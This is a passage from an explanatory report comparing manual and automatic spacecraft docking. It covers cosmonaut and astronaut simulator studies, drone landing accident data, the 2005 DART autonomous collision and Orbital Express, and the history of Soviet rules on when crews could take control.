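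The average Kt was 0.634 on Mir and 0.875 on the ISS. For the final approach alone, the averages were closer, at 0.814 and 0.839, and the main tests found no significant difference. A separate analysis of the moment of contact found better results on the ISS. Johannes and colleagues estimated from the passes and failures that a cosmonaut had an average 80 percent chance of succeeding in the next simulated docking. A failure could mean a slightly excessive speed or angle rather than a collision. Still, one failure in five is a lot for trained cosmonauts, and it makes the misses in the simulated reruns of Tsibliyev's approach less surprising.

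The experts chose the safe ranges and weights by judgement, so Johannes and colleagues checked the resulting score against one built with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of measurements that vary together. The two overall scores agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.55. The two scores for the final approach hardly agreed (0.06), and the researchers concluded that the expert score for this phase needed improvement. A small difference between two cosmonauts on that score should carry little weight.

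### Skill without practice

On selected missions to Mir, docking skill fell below safety requirements after about 90 days without practice. This is the best-known result of the research, but Johannes and colleagues call it preliminary. They did not test it again because their cosmonauts on the ISS practised every month. Tsibliyev had gone about four months without a simulator when he flew Progress M-34.

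They think practice explains most of the improvement from Mir to the ISS. The cosmonauts on Mir used the simulator irregularly and flew three tasks per session, while those on the ISS flew five. Cosmonauts from Mir also kept improving after they returned to Earth, which suggests that they had not finished learning before their mission. But the pictures were also better on the ISS, different people took part, and the first cosmonauts on Mir had barely seen the simulator before they left, because the equipment arrived when they were already in orbit. The figures are consistent with a strong effect of practice, but they cannot show how quickly an individual's skill fades or how much training would maintain it.

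Computers do not lose skill between dockings, which is a valid argument for automating a task that a crew performs only once or twice in six months. The experiment on the two stations cannot show how large this advantage is, because it included no automatic approaches to compare with the cosmonauts' manual ones.

### Letting a computer turn the craft

Du, Niu and colleagues (2019) compared two levels of automation in *Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness in Manual and Automation-Aided Rendezvous and Docking*. The 15 novices were graduate students. The 12 experts were four astronauts, five reserve astronauts and three trainers, each with at least 300 class hours of manual docking. Everyone flew six approaches to a Chinese space laboratory from 120 m, some fully by hand and some with a computer controlling the craft's attitude. When the computer controlled attitude, the pilot only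 had to control the craft's position, but was still responsible for taking over if the computer failed.

The researchers combined position, angle and speed at contact into a score for accuracy, and time and propellant into a score for efficiency. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| | By hand | Computer controls attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, accuracy | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Experts, accuracy | 0.97 | 0.93 |
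| Novices, efficiency | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Experts, efficiency | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The computer helped the novices a great deal. They also reported a lower workload and a better understanding of what was going on. Even with this help, they docked less accurately than the experts did by hand, so 300 hours of training improved accuracy more than automatic attitude control did.

Du and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that automation can harm experienced operators. The experts' accuracy fell by 0.04, which was not statistically significant, and their workload and overall awareness of the situation hardly changed. Two components of awareness fell slightly, but again not significantly. The experts also became more efficient. They had trained only on manual control and were using the automatic mode for the first time, so any small loss of accuracy could well disappear with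 practice.

The statistics also look more certain than they should, because the analysis apparently treats each person's three approaches in one mode as flights by three different people, turning 27 participants into 81 cases. The novices' improvement in accuracy is so large that it would probably still appear in a stricter analysis, but the smaller effects might not.

This is the best evidence among the docking experiments that a computer can improve on a human pilot, but only for attitude control, which is half of the task. Attitude control suits a computer because the craft can measure its own rotation continuously, while a pilot has to work out from a flat picture whether he is turning or drifting. The pilots always controlled the other half themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether the experts would have done even better if the computer had flown the whole docking. The computer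 also never failed during the experiment, and Du and colleagues warn that people who learn to dock only with its help may lack the skill to take over when it does.

### Aids for the pilot

A computer can also help a pilot without taking over an axis of control. In *Handling Qualities Evaluation of Pilot Tools for Spacecraft Docking in Earth Orbit* (Bilimoria, Mueller and Frost, 2009), twelve test pilots, ten of them current or former shuttle astronauts, flew 617 simulated dockings in a moving cockpit at Ames. They flew the last 3 m at 3 cm per second in a craft modelled on Orion, NASA's capsule for flights to the Moon. The craft held its attitude automatically, but its thrusters did not push through its centre of mass, so each sideways push also turned it slightly.

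The pilots rated the craft from 1 (best) to 10 on the Cooper–Harper scale, which test pilots have used since 1969. A pilot first decides whether his flying met preset limits, then how hard he had to work. Ratings of 1 to 3 form Level 1, which NASA requires for normal operations. Ratings of 4 to 6 form Level 2, which may be acceptable when something has gone wrong. Ratings of 7 to 9 form Level 3, which is good enough only for reaching a safe state after a major failure.

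With only cross-hairs on the camera picture and the tighter of two attitude control settings, about 40 percent of the pilots gave a Level 1 rating and the rest gave Level 2. The researchers then tried several aids, all of which improved the ratings. One display showed how far the craft had turned from its intended attitude, and another showed where it would make contact if it kept its present course. A third showed exactly how many pulses to give in each direction, as calculated by the computer, so the pilot only had to move the lever.

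In the configuration with the best result, the computer made a correction the pilots could not see. Whenever a pilot moved the craft sideways, it simultaneously fired other thrusters to cancel the unwanted turn. An ordinary attitude controller corrects a turn only after the craft has turned too far, but this one prevented most of the turn. It was the only configuration that every pilot rated Level 1. The experiment suggests that removing a difficulty from the controls is better than giving the pilot more information about it. However, the ratings measure ease and precision as a pilot experiences them, so they cannot be used to assess fully automatic docking.

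### Orion in the simulator and in flight

Orion can dock automatically, but NASA also requires that its crew be able to dock it by hand. *Orion Handling Qualities During ISS Proximity Operations and Docking*, by Stephens, Vos and colleagues, describes two sets of simulator tests from 2008 and 2010. All the pilots were experienced astronauts, and in both sets the computer held the spacecraft's attitude.

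In the first set, ten astronauts flew the last 6 m to the ISS at about 3 cm per second. Every recorded docking met the strictest limits, which allowed an error of 2.5 cm to the side and 3 mm per second in closing speed. Nine of the ten astronauts gave Level 1 ratings both when the station held still and when it swayed. The tenth gave a 4 and a 5. He had seen the swaying station change direction just before contact and had to make a last-second correction. In the second set, five astronauts began 91 m from the station, brought Orion into line with the docking port and stopped there. All five gave Level 1 ratings, although several sometimes pushed the hand controller in the wrong direction.

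These results are impressive, but the conditions were favourable. Orion's simulated instruments gave its position and speed without any error. The astronauts wore office clothes instead of spacesuits. They could practise for as long as they liked, and an astronaut who was happy with a practice run could count it as the first recorded run, while a bad practice run did not count. This makes the performance look more reliable than it would be in a single attempt in orbit. The simulator recorded how much propellant the astronauts used, but Stephens and colleagues report only ratings, workload and whether each run met its limits. They ran no automatic dockings for comparison because they were testing whether the craft met NASA's requirement.

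Astronauts first flew Orion by hand in space in April 2026, on the Artemis II mission around the Moon. Soon after launch, the crew practiced for about 70 minutes, approaching and backing away from their rocket's spent upper stage, which served as a target, according to NASA. At the end, Orion moved off with an automatic burn, Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* reports. Later in the flight, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took turns at the controls for 41 minutes and tried two thruster modes, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4*. Starlust's *Artemis II mission update* reports that mission managers cancelled a third session to make time for a test of the propulsion system.

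The crew were delighted with how Orion handled. "It flew better than the sim in all areas," the pilot, Victor Glover, said in SpaceNews' *Artemis 2 astronauts praise performance of Orion*. The commander, Reid Wiseman, told David (2026), in *Artemis II pilot thanks NASA for letting him fly Orion by hand*, that it had "handled incredibly well". Their remarks agree with the simulator ratings and give some reassurance that the simulator did not make Orion seem easier to fly than it is. But they are impressions rather than ratings against fixed limits, and they don't show how much propellant the manual flying used. The crew also did not dock, so the flight did not test the last few metres of an approach, where the tolerances are tightest.

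### Drones landed by hand and by computer

Spacecraft have docked too few times to provide useful accident statistics. Military drones land far more often, and pilots land some types by hand while computers land others. Drone landings therefore allow a comparison between manual control and full automation, which the docking experiments did not.

In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, Williams (2004) reviewed drone accidents in the US Army, Navy and Air Force for the Federal Aviation Administration. Human factors were involved in 21 to 68 percent of accidents, depending on the aircraft. A pilot standing near the runway landed two older types, the Army's Hunter and the Navy's Pioneer, by sight with a control box. When the aircraft flew towards the pilot, left and right were reversed, so the pilot had to swap the steering commands mentally. Landing errors accounted for nearly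 half of the Hunter's human-factors accidents and about two-thirds of the Pioneer's. The Army's Shadow, which landed automatically, had the lowest share of accidents involving human factors, at 21 percent.

These figures don't establish that the computer did better, because they give the share of accidents caused by human error, not the accident rate. Suppose two types of drone each make 10,000 flights. One has 20 accidents and the other has 50, and human error causes ten in each case. The share is 50 percent for the first type and 20 percent for the second, although people caused the same number of accidents with both. The second type has a lower share only because it breaks down more often. This matters in practice because Williams found that mechanical and electrical failures caused more accidents than human error in most of the aircraft he studied.

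The aircraft also differed in more than their landing systems. The Pioneer sometimes had to fly into a net on a ship, which is difficult for any pilot or computer. The Shadow takes off from a catapult, so its operators could not make the take-off errors that Hunter pilots made. The pilot's awkward position beside the runway is a problem with only one method of manual landing. A pilot who sees through a camera in the aircraft's nose does not have to reverse his commands, though he has the flat picture and narrow view that trouble docking pilots.

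A later pair of aircraft, the Air Force's Predator and the Army's Gray Eagle, allows a closer comparison because both come from the same manufacturer and have similar designs. Air Force pilots landed the Predator by hand using a nose camera, while the Gray Eagle lands automatically, monitored by soldiers who mostly have no training as pilots of crewed aircraft. If the Gray Eagle has fewer accidents per landing, better crew training cannot be the reason. But the Gray Eagle is also newer and heavier, and the two services fly different missions from different bases, in different winds. The cleanest test would compare accidents per landing for a single type of aircraft before and after it receives an automatic landing system, with the same crews and bases.

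## DART, 2005: an autonomous spacecraft runs out of propellant and hits its target

In April 2005 NASA's Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) spacecraft tried to approach a satellite with no human control. None of the earlier docking experiments had automated the whole approach. DART, which is unrelated to the spacecraft of the same name that NASA deliberately crashed into an asteroid in 2022, used propellant much too fast, hit the satellite at about 1.5 m/s and then ended its mission early. Automatic systems had failed before, as Igla did on Soyuz 15 in 1974, but DART wasted propellant by correcting errors that its earlier corrections had caused, a fault more often blamed on pilots like Beregovoi.

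NASA withheld the full investigation report, citing export rules, and published a ten-page summary, *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*. The summary criticises both NASA and its contractor, Orbital Sciences, so it does not read like an attempt to protect either.

### The plan and the navigation system

Orbital Sciences built both DART and its target, MUBLCOM, a small military communications satellite that had been in orbit since 1999. According to NASA's mission press kit, *Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology* (2005), DART weighed 363 kg and was to finish its work in about 24 hours. It would climb from a lower orbit to a point 3 km behind MUBLCOM, move in to 1 km, and then make a series of approaches, some as close as 5 m. After retreating and flying around the satellite, it would repeat much of this.

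Software called the "mission manager" replaced the ground controllers. According to the press kit, it could skip events, change their order and replan the mission in flight. DART sent data to the ground but could not receive commands. The designers considered this appropriate for a demonstration of autonomy, and it also suited a cheap mission.

At long range, DART compared readings from GPS receivers on both spacecraft to find its position and speed relative to MUBLCOM. For the last few hundred metres it had the Advanced Video Guidance Sensor (AVGS), which shone lasers at reflectors on MUBLCOM and photographed the reflections. Between 500 and 200 m, the sensor would give only MUBLCOM's direction. Within 200 m, it would also give distance and relative orientation.

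The navigation software continuously predicted DART's position from its last estimated position and speed, and compared this with new measurements. If the two disagreed, it moved the estimate part of the way towards the measurement. A setting called the gain determined how far. If they disagreed by more than a fixed limit, the software reset itself, discarding the estimate and starting again from the main GPS receiver's readings.

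### Why the thrusters kept firing

That receiver's speed readings were always wrong by about 0.6 m/s. After an initial disagreement triggered a reset, the software adopted the wrong speed, and its calculated position drifted from the measured one until the difference reached the limit again and triggered another reset. NASA found that these resets occurred about once every three minutes throughout the mission, roughly 200 times before the collision.

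A simplified example shows how the error used up propellant. Suppose DART is at rest where it should be, 1 km behind MUBLCOM. The receiver's position readings are correct, but its velocity readings are all 0.6 m/s too high in the forward direction. The software ignores all measurements between resets and plans for any return to the correct point to take three minutes.

1. After a reset, the software has a forward speed of 0.6 m/s and fires the thrusters to cancel it. DART was really at rest, so it now drifts backwards at 0.6 m/s.
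2. Three minutes later DART is 108 m too far back, and the software resets. It now has the correct position. For the speed, the receiver adds 0.6 to −0.6 and reports zero.
3. To cover 108 m in three minutes, the software fires the thrusters for a forward speed of 0.6 m/s. This merely stops the backward drift. DART stays 108 m too far back while its calculated position moves forwards.
4. After three minutes the calculated position reaches the correct point, and the software fires the thrusters backwards to stop there. DART again drifts backwards at 0.6 m/s. The next reset gives a position 108 m too far back and a speed of zero, just as before.

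From then on, the same two firings repeat every three minutes. Each pair changes DART's speed by 1.2 m/s in total and brings it no closer to where it should be. The thrusters used nitrogen gas with a specific impulse of 60 seconds, which gives an exhaust speed of 589 m/s, so each pair costs

363 × 1.2 / 589 = 0.74 kg.

According to the press kit, the tank could hold at least 22.7 kg of gas, which would last about an hour and a half at this rate. Spaceflight Now's *NASA autopilot test suffers crippling flaw* (2005) reports 70 pounds (32 kg), which would last a little over two hours.

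A single wrong reading would have led DART to make one or two unnecessary corrections, but a constant error can keep causing them indefinitely, because the receiver measures the result of each correction with the same error.

The real software did use the measurements between resets, but the gain was too low. Suppose it compares the calculated and measured positions once a second and removes a fraction g of the difference. The wrong speed adds 0.6 m to the difference every second, so the difference stops growing when

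g × difference = 0.6 m.

The difference levels off at 6 m if g is 0.1, but grows towards 60 m if g is 0.01. With a limit of 50 m, the software would never reset again at the higher gain, but would reset about every three minutes at the lower one. These values are invented, but when the investigators reanalysed DART's test data, they also found that the original, higher gain would have ended the cycle of resets.

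The guidance system increased the waste of propellant by continually correcting DART's path. A system that made a few planned corrections would have coped better with the faulty estimates.

### The missed switch and the collision

To turn on the sensor's distance measurements, DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 m, 200 m behind MUBLCOM. It missed the sphere by less than 2 m, so the AVGS kept supplying only the direction of the satellite. Its measurements of direction grew more accurate as DART came closer, so the guidance system steered straight at MUBLCOM with no reliable measure of the distance.

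When DART hit the satellite, DART's navigation system estimated that the satellite was 130 m away and that DART was retreating at 0.3 m/s. Because even this false distance was well under 200 m, a rule that turned on the distance measurements anywhere within 200 m, rather than only inside a small sphere, would probably have worked despite the navigation errors.

DART had a collision avoidance system, which activated 83 seconds before the impact. At 1.5 m/s, Dart would have had about 125 m left. Two of its sixteen small thrusters, each with a force of 3.6 newtons, could have stopped it in

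1.5² / (2 × 7.2/363) = 57 m,

using less than 1 kg of gas. DART therefore had enough room and thrust to stop, and it also had the gas, since about 30 percent remained in the tank. But the avoidance system took its position and speed from the same navigation software as the guidance system, so its response was useless. Tsibliyev had no measurement of his closing rate in 1997, whereas DART's computer had one that was wrong by 1.8 m/s.

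Just under four minutes after the collision, DART began its programmed departure because its software calculated that the gas supply was almost gone. The software had overestimated how fast the thrusters used gas. MUBLCOM went into a slightly higher orbit and worked again after an automatic restart. DART met none of its 14 objectives for proximity operations, although the launch and the long-range rendezvous succeeded.

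### What the controllers could see

Controllers had evidence of a problem for most of the flight. The first data, about half an hour after launch, contained larger navigation errors than expected, though Spaceflight Now suggests that officials recognised their importance only in hindsight. About eight hours into the mission, when DART left its waiting orbit for the final approach, it began to use far too much gas. Controllers realised that the mission would probably end early, but they had no means of sending a command in the two to three hours that remained before the collision.

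Controllers also received data only in bursts, 30 to 60 minutes apart, as DART passed over ground stations. If they had been able to send commands, this would probably still have been often enough for them to intervene. The plan allowed 76 minutes for the move from 3 km to 1 km behind MUBLCOM, so at least one set of data should have arrived during the move, and controllers could then have told DART to leave. An order to hold position would have been less useful, because the faulty corrections would have continued.

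Human supervision would probably have prevented the collision without saving the rest of the mission. Controllers would have had much more trouble repairing the fault than avoiding the target. Spaceflight Now points out that DART's batteries lasted just 24 hours, which left little time to find and correct the fault, and the investigation later took more than four months.

It could have prevented the collision only if controllers had acted on the gas consumption or the navigation errors, because the distance in the telemetry would have misled them as it misled the avoidance system. The day after the flight, Spaceflight Now still reported that DART had come no closer than 302 feet (92 m), and NASA did not yet know that it had hit anything. The project manager, Jim Snoddy, knew only that the thrusters had fired as commanded. "It was doing what the guidance told it to go do," he said.

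A person watching a camera picture would have had a better chance, because at a true distance of 13 m MUBLCOM would have looked ten times as wide as it should have at 130 m. DART had similar information aboard. Howard and Bryan explain in *DART AVGS Performance* that the sensor recorded the positions of up to six bright spots reflected from the satellite. The navigation software took only the direction from these data. After the accident, analysts used the spacing between the spots to work out how DART had approached and estimated an impact speed of about 1.4 m/s.

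### How the error survived testing

The wrong speed came from the receiver, but it did harm only because of a poorly documented software change. Before the change, the navigation system did not use the receiver's speed reading directly. Afterwards it used the reading at every reset, but most of the team did not know this. The engineers who tested the receiver saw no need to correct the error because they thought nobody used the reading. The press kit mentions thousands of simulated scenarios, but the simulated receiver measured speed perfectly, so running more of them could not have revealed the error.

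The gain had a similar history. Engineers found that a simulation was missing a unit conversion. They corrected it and then lowered the gain, because this seemed to improve the approach in simulations. Launch was close, and under schedule pressure they did not properly test the new setting with the flight hardware and software. The design requirements had also allowed speed errors of up to 2 m/s, but the system could not cope with even a third of that.

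Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told SpaceNews (2006) that the designers had not listened to experts the project was paying to advise them. He also said export rules had made it hard for Orbital Sciences to talk freely with the British company that supplied the receiver. NASA had chosen DART as a risky, low-budget experiment, then made it an early milestone in its exploration plans without tightening its supervision to match. Orbital Sciences' spokesman, Barry Beneski, replied that the mission had been experimental from the start and all the technology was new.

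Croomes insisted that "this almost worked". That is fair about the collision, which DART might well have avoided if it had flown 2 m to one side at the right moment. But the investigators calculated that the remaining gas would have lasted only minutes longer, so DART would still have failed to finish its mission.

People made all these mistakes before launch, so DART is a poor example of a computer doing worse than a person at a task it was properly equipped for. But every automatic system depends on its designers in this way, so any comparison with pilots has to count the designers' mistakes among the failures of automation.

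### Orbital Express, 2007

Two years later, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, flew a $300 million mission called Orbital Express, in which controllers could intervene. Boeing's spacecraft ASTRO practised separating from a smaller one, NextSat, and docking with it again. At its highest levels of autonomy, ASTRO needed no approval from the ground, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Orbital Express*. On 5 May 2007 it backed away to 10 m and returned while controllers only watched. It used about half the propellant Boeing had predicted (Cowing, 2007, *DARPA's Orbital Express Encounters Serious Sensor Flight Computer Anomaly*).

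Controllers had already rescued the mission once. Just after launch, while the two craft were still joined, a guidance fault kept ASTRO from pointing its solar panels properly at the Sun. The controllers used NextSat to turn both craft towards the Sun until they could send ASTRO corrected software. Controllers could not have turned DART with a second craft or sent it corrected software.

The navigation failure came on 11 May, when ASTRO was 10 m from NextSat and the computer that processed its sensor data broke down. Onboard software immediately began an abort that took ASTRO towards a holding point 120 m away. As the ground team responded, ASTRO's control software went into free drift, in which a craft coasts without correcting its path (Clark, 2007, *Computer problem interrupts satellite servicing demo*). The two craft drifted several kilometres apart before a spare computer took over processing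 the sensor data.

*Orbital Express Advanced Video Guidance Sensor* reports that ASTRO and NextSat stayed apart for eight days. Controllers worked out a path back, and ASTRO then flew it and docked by itself. Its main docking sensor was a version of the AVGS, which began tracking NextSat at 150 m and this time supplied distances.

The software aborted the approach at 10 m, where there was no time for someone on the ground to understand the fault. Controllers then brought ASTRO back from several kilometres away with a failed computer, a situation for which the software had no prepared plan. But ASTRO's fault was easier to detect than DART's, because a broken computer stops sending data, while a receiver whose velocity readings are wrong by 0.6 m/s seems to be working. DART's designers had considered what would happen if a navigation component failed completely, but not if it became less accurate.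 Orbital Express does not show that its software would have caught an error of that kind. But it carried cameras and a laser rangefinder as well as the AVGS, and its controllers could have stopped an approach if the readings disagreed.

The team paused separated flights for almost a month to study the failure. The mission went on to meet all its success criteria, according to Friend. In the last test, at the end of June, ASTRO approached NextSat from 7 km away and caught it with its robot arm. Controllers had to step in briefly to line up the docking ports (Clark, 2007, *In-space satellite servicing tests come to an end*).

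## Who may take control: Soviet, Russian and American rules since 1961

Nobody could take control of DART in flight because its designers had given controllers no way to send it commands. On a crewed spacecraft, designers decide which controls the crew will have, and mission managers decide when the crew may use them. Both decisions depend on how much they trust pilots, and the engineers who built the first Soviet spacecraft trusted pilots very little.

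### The lock on Vostok

Yuri Gagarin flew into orbit on 12 April 1961 in a Vostok spacecraft with four switches on its control panel. Mercury, the American counterpart, had 56. Both craft could fly with nobody aboard, but a Mercury astronaut could override the automatic system in many tasks, including separating the capsule from its rocket and releasing the parachute. A Vostok cosmonaut could take manual control only in an emergency, and only to turn the craft to the right attitude for the return to Earth and fire the braking rocket.

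Before Gagarin's flight in 1961, the people responsible for it were worried because nobody knew how a person's mind would react to space. Nine days before the launch, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked at a meeting of the party leadership whether a cosmonaut could work and stay psychologically stable in orbit, and the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had to give his personal assurance. Korolev wanted Gagarin to look at the equipment and touch nothing. The leading physician, Vladimir Yazdovskii, wanted to give him more to do, and doctors argued that a busy cosmonaut would have less attention to spare for fear. Officials eventually let Gagarin check equipment before launch, keep a log and report by radio.

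The designers also blocked the manual orientation system with a digital lock, in case Gagarin became psychologically unstable and ignored his instructions. They debated whether to radio him the combination in an emergency or give it to him in advance, and settled on a sealed envelope inside the cabin. If he could open the envelope, read the number and enter it, he was presumably fit to steer. But according to Gerovitch, two people independently told Gagarin the combination before launch, so that he would not lose time opening the envelope in an emergency.

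Telling Gagarin the code defeated the purpose of the lock on the manual controls, since a panicking man can also enter a number he has memorised. The people who told him evidently considered a delay in taking control more dangerous than a mental breakdown. Gagarin never had to steer, so the flight could not show whether they were right.

The manual controls were locked for fear of a breakdown. Vostok was so automatic for a different reason, which was that the same design had to fly with and without a crew. Konstantin Feoktistov's group had won approval for the piloted craft by presenting it as an automatic reconnaissance satellite that could return its cameras to Earth, though some officials questioned why it carried voice radios. The engineers finished the automatic system before they began work on manual controls. Boris Raushenbakh, who led this work, said the cosmonaut had to be convinced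 that he could save himself if everything else failed, so the engineers gave Gagarin manual controls partly to reassure him.

Soviet spacecraft designers preferred to explain the automation by weight. Their rocket could lift a 4.5-ton craft, while the Americans could launch at most 1.8 tons, so Soviet craft had room for duplicate automatic equipment. Gerovitch replies that the designers could have used the extra weight for better manual controls instead. The designers admitted that they needed the duplicates because their equipment was so unreliable.

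### The engineers' case and the cosmonauts' case

As the designers moved on to Soyuz, a craft meant for rendezvous and docking, the two groups argued over how to divide the work. Engineers pointed out that automation would let them test the craft without risking anyone's life, choose cosmonauts by lower standards and train them faster. Above all, they wanted to prevent human error. Feoktistov told the cosmonauts that automatic systems would in principle do all the work, "in order to avoid any accidental human errors".

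The argument about testing was strong. In 1967 and 1968 the Soviet Union made eight uncrewed attempts to launch the L1, a craft designed to carry two men around the Moon. All eight had failures that might have killed a crew.

The cosmonauts answered that a person can deal with situations that nobody foresaw, work around failed equipment and repair it. They wanted designers to plan the crew's work first and then specify the machinery, rather than fit a person into a finished system. Aircraft designers regularly consulted experienced pilots, but the cosmonauts had little chance of similar influence because the Air Force trained them while a separate ministry built their spacecraft. Vasily Mishin, who succeeded Korolev in 1966, dealt with this problem by training his engineers as cosmonauts.

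These two arguments are compatible, since one is about routine tasks and the other about unforeseen faults. The Soviet programme trained crews for the routine tasks, and its training manual named repetition as the main method. Igor Poletaev, a Soviet specialist in cybernetics, had argued that an operator works better the more he works like an automaton. Repetition reduces slips but does little to prepare crews for faults they have never practised. Valentina Ponomareva, an engineer and pilot who trained as a cosmonaut but never flew, wrote that a cosmonaut also needed "the ability to break rules".

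### Voskhod 2: a failure that nobody had planned for

In March 1965, Pavel Belyayev and Alexei Leonov were preparing to return to Earth in Voskhod 2 when the automatic system shut down the thrusters that turned the craft. The thrusters worked, but an error in the system's mathematical model made them register as faulty. An automatic block kept the braking rocket from firing unless the craft was correctly oriented, so the crew could not leave orbit. After some discussion, ground control told them to turn the craft by hand.

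The cabin made this very awkward. To fit in equipment for Leonov's spacewalk, the designers had moved the optical sight and the hand controller to the left of the commander's seat, where he could not use them sitting down. Belyayev took off his helmet and lay across both seats. Leonov crawled under his own seat and held Belyayev by the torso to keep him from floating up and blocking the sight. Before firing the rocket, both men had to get back into their seats to balance the craft, which took 30 to 40 seconds. At an orbital speed of about 7.8 km/s, that delay alone moved the landing point by 230 to 310 km. They came down in thick forest and spent two nights in the snow.

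This is good evidence for the cosmonauts' view. An unforeseen software error disabled working equipment, and the crew got home because they could steer. The long landing counts against the cabin layout more than against human steering. The engineers had moved the controls because they thought a crew was very unlikely to need them.

The investigators first criticised the design, which made it impossible to steer from the seats, and the crew, who had broken the rules. In the final report they dropped one criticism in exchange for dropping the other. This protected everyone involved, but it meant the official findings omitted the main lesson for designers, that a backup has to be usable.

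Two years later, on Soyuz 1, Vladimir Komarov also had to orient his craft by hand, using a method he and the ground team worked out during the flight. Gagarin, who was speaking to him from the ground, asked a leading designer of the control system what they could have done without a human aboard. But when the automatic parachute release failed during the landing, Komarov had no manual override, and he died.

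### Soyuz 8: waiting for permission

Soviet designers gave every critical system three separate means of control: automatic, by radio from the ground, and manual. But a cosmonaut needed permission from the ground for any critical action. Gerovitch therefore sees the dispute over human and automatic control as partly a dispute between people on the ground and people aboard.

Leonov had already ignored this rule once. At the end of his spacewalk on Voskhod 2, his suit had swollen too much for him to get back into the airlock. He should have reported this and waited for instructions. Instead he lowered the suit's pressure without asking, because he did not want to make the controllers nervous and thought that only he could resolve the situation.

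Vladimir Shatalov and Aleksei Yeliseyev followed the rule on Soyuz 8 in October 1969. When the Igla radar system failed about 1,000 m from Soyuz 7, they asked permission to approach manually. While they waited for an answer, the distance grew to about 3,000 m, too far for a manual approach. If the ships were separating at 2 m/s, they would have drifted the extra 2,000 m in about 17 minutes.

The crew missed a chance to dock because of the delay, though they might not have docked anyway, since Shatalov's attempt the next day failed for lack of instruments. Nikolai Kamanin complained in his diary that the designers had assumed the automation would work flawlessly and had left the crew no reliable way to control the spacecraft when it failed. Officials nevertheless held the cosmonauts responsible.

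Asking permission makes sense when ground control knows more than the crew and the problem will not get worse while the crew waits for an answer. Neither condition clearly held on Soyuz 8. Mission planners could have authorized the crew before launch to approach manually if Igla failed within a certain distance of the target. Ground control would still have made the decision, but the crew would not have had to wait for it.

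### Soyuz 15: a crew in reserve

In August 1974 Gennady Sarafanov and Lev Dyomin approached the space station Salyut 3 in Soyuz 15, with the automatic docking system Igla in control. Igla measured the distance wrongly, and the ship accelerated when it should have braked, narrowly missing the station. A second automatic approach ended in another dangerous flyby. The crew then proposed to dock by hand, but ground control refused because too little propellant remained.

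Engineers argued that the crew should have recognised the fault at once and taken over. Training officials replied that this fault was not on the list of emergencies, so the crew had never practised it. Both cosmonauts received an official reprimand, and neither flew again. The Soviet authorities had a reason to blame the crew, because a Soyuz was due to dock with an American Apollo spacecraft a year later and the Americans, worried about the Soviet rendezvous system, had asked for an explanation.

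Gerovitch describes the crew as a "cold reserve", like a spare machine that nobody has switched on. An example with invented figures shows how little time such a crew may have. Suppose a craft is 300 m from a station and closing at 2 m/s when the automatic system, which should soon start to brake, begins to accelerate by 0.05 m/s each second. The pilot takes over after t seconds and brakes equally hard. From the start of the fault until it stops, the craft covers

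40 + 4t + 0.05t² metres.

This reaches 300 m when t is 42, so he has 42 seconds to notice the fault, understand it and take over. If the system had merely failed to brake, he would have had 130 seconds.

For much of that time the pilot can see little change. After 10 seconds of false acceleration, the craft is only 2.5 m closer than if it had coasted, and the station looks 1 percent larger. After 20 seconds, nearly half the available time, it looks 4 percent larger. He may hear the thrusters, but he expects them to fire at about this stage. If his distance reading comes from the same radar as the computer's, it will be wrong in the same way.

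A pilot who is flying by hand knows which way he last pushed the controller and what should happen next, so he can easily notice a wrong movement. A pilot who has only been watching must first work out how the craft is moving, and decide whether the fault lies in the ship, the display or his own judgement. If he takes over from a working system and then fails to dock, he is responsible for the failure. On Soyuz, controllers also expected him to ask before taking over.

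Airline pilots face a similar difficulty. American accident investigators had warned that some autopilot failures tilt an aircraft too slowly for the crew to feel, so the crew may not notice until the aircraft is far from its proper attitude (Federal Register, 1999). In 2022 the Federal Aviation Administration was drafting advice that included more manual flying, because crews still had trouble managing automation (Werfelman, *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, 2022). More practice should make pilots better at flying after they take over, but it will help them less with noticing that they need to.

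All this excuses the Soyuz 15 crew for the first flyby, but less so for the second. By then they did not have to spot a subtle fault, and officials criticized them for not shutting the system down after it first failed. But controllers also knew about the first flyby, and the crew needed their permission for critical actions, so the ground shared responsibility for trying the same system again and for using the propellant that a manual attempt would have needed.

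Soviet managers responded by setting up a group in mission control to prepare procedures for rendezvous emergencies and advise the flight director during an approach. They also gave cosmonauts the job of flying the last 200 to 300 m by hand, so a crew would already be steering when the distance became dangerous.

### Soyuz 25 and the rule of automatic docking

The second change lasted about three years. In October 1977 Vladimir Kovalyonok and Valery Ryumin, who later, as an Energia manager, criticized Tsibliyev's flying, manually flew Soyuz 25 toward the Salyut 6 station. When they had almost touched it, they thought they were facing the station's underside instead of its docking port, and they quickly turned away. Several more attempts failed and left them with too little propellant to back away, so the ship stayed close to the station for several orbits.

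They had been looking at the docking port all along, but from a slightly unusual angle that the simulator had never shown them. Like Beregovoi on Soyuz 3, they misread a target that they had seen in too few variations on the ground. In their case, though, the repeated training may itself have done harm. It had given them what Gerovitch, drawing on Chertok's memoir, calls a "conditional reflex", which kept them from recognising a view slightly different from the one they had practised.

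Mission planners decided never again to send up a crew of only beginners. They also made automatic docking the normal method and allowed cosmonauts to take over only if the automatic system failed.

If the history of these flights were the only argument for this rule, it would be a weak one. Managers gave pilots the last stretch after one automatic failure and took it away after one manual failure, and a single flight says little about how often either method fails. The rule has a better justification in simple arithmetic. Suppose the automatic system fails in one approach out of 100, an invented figure, and a pilot fails in one out of five, the rate that Johannes and colleagues estimated for simulated dockings in orbit. In 100 approaches one would then expect

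pilots alone: 20 failures

automatic system alone: 1 failure

automatic system, with a pilot as backup: 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 failures.

The rule discourages crews from taking over on a suspicion because needless takeovers can lose more dockings than the backup saves. By the same figures, if crews needlessly took over in five of the 99 approaches that were going well, they would lose one docking on average, while the backup saves only 0.8. Crews therefore need good evidence before they intervene, but gathering it takes time, so the rule also makes late takeovers more likely.

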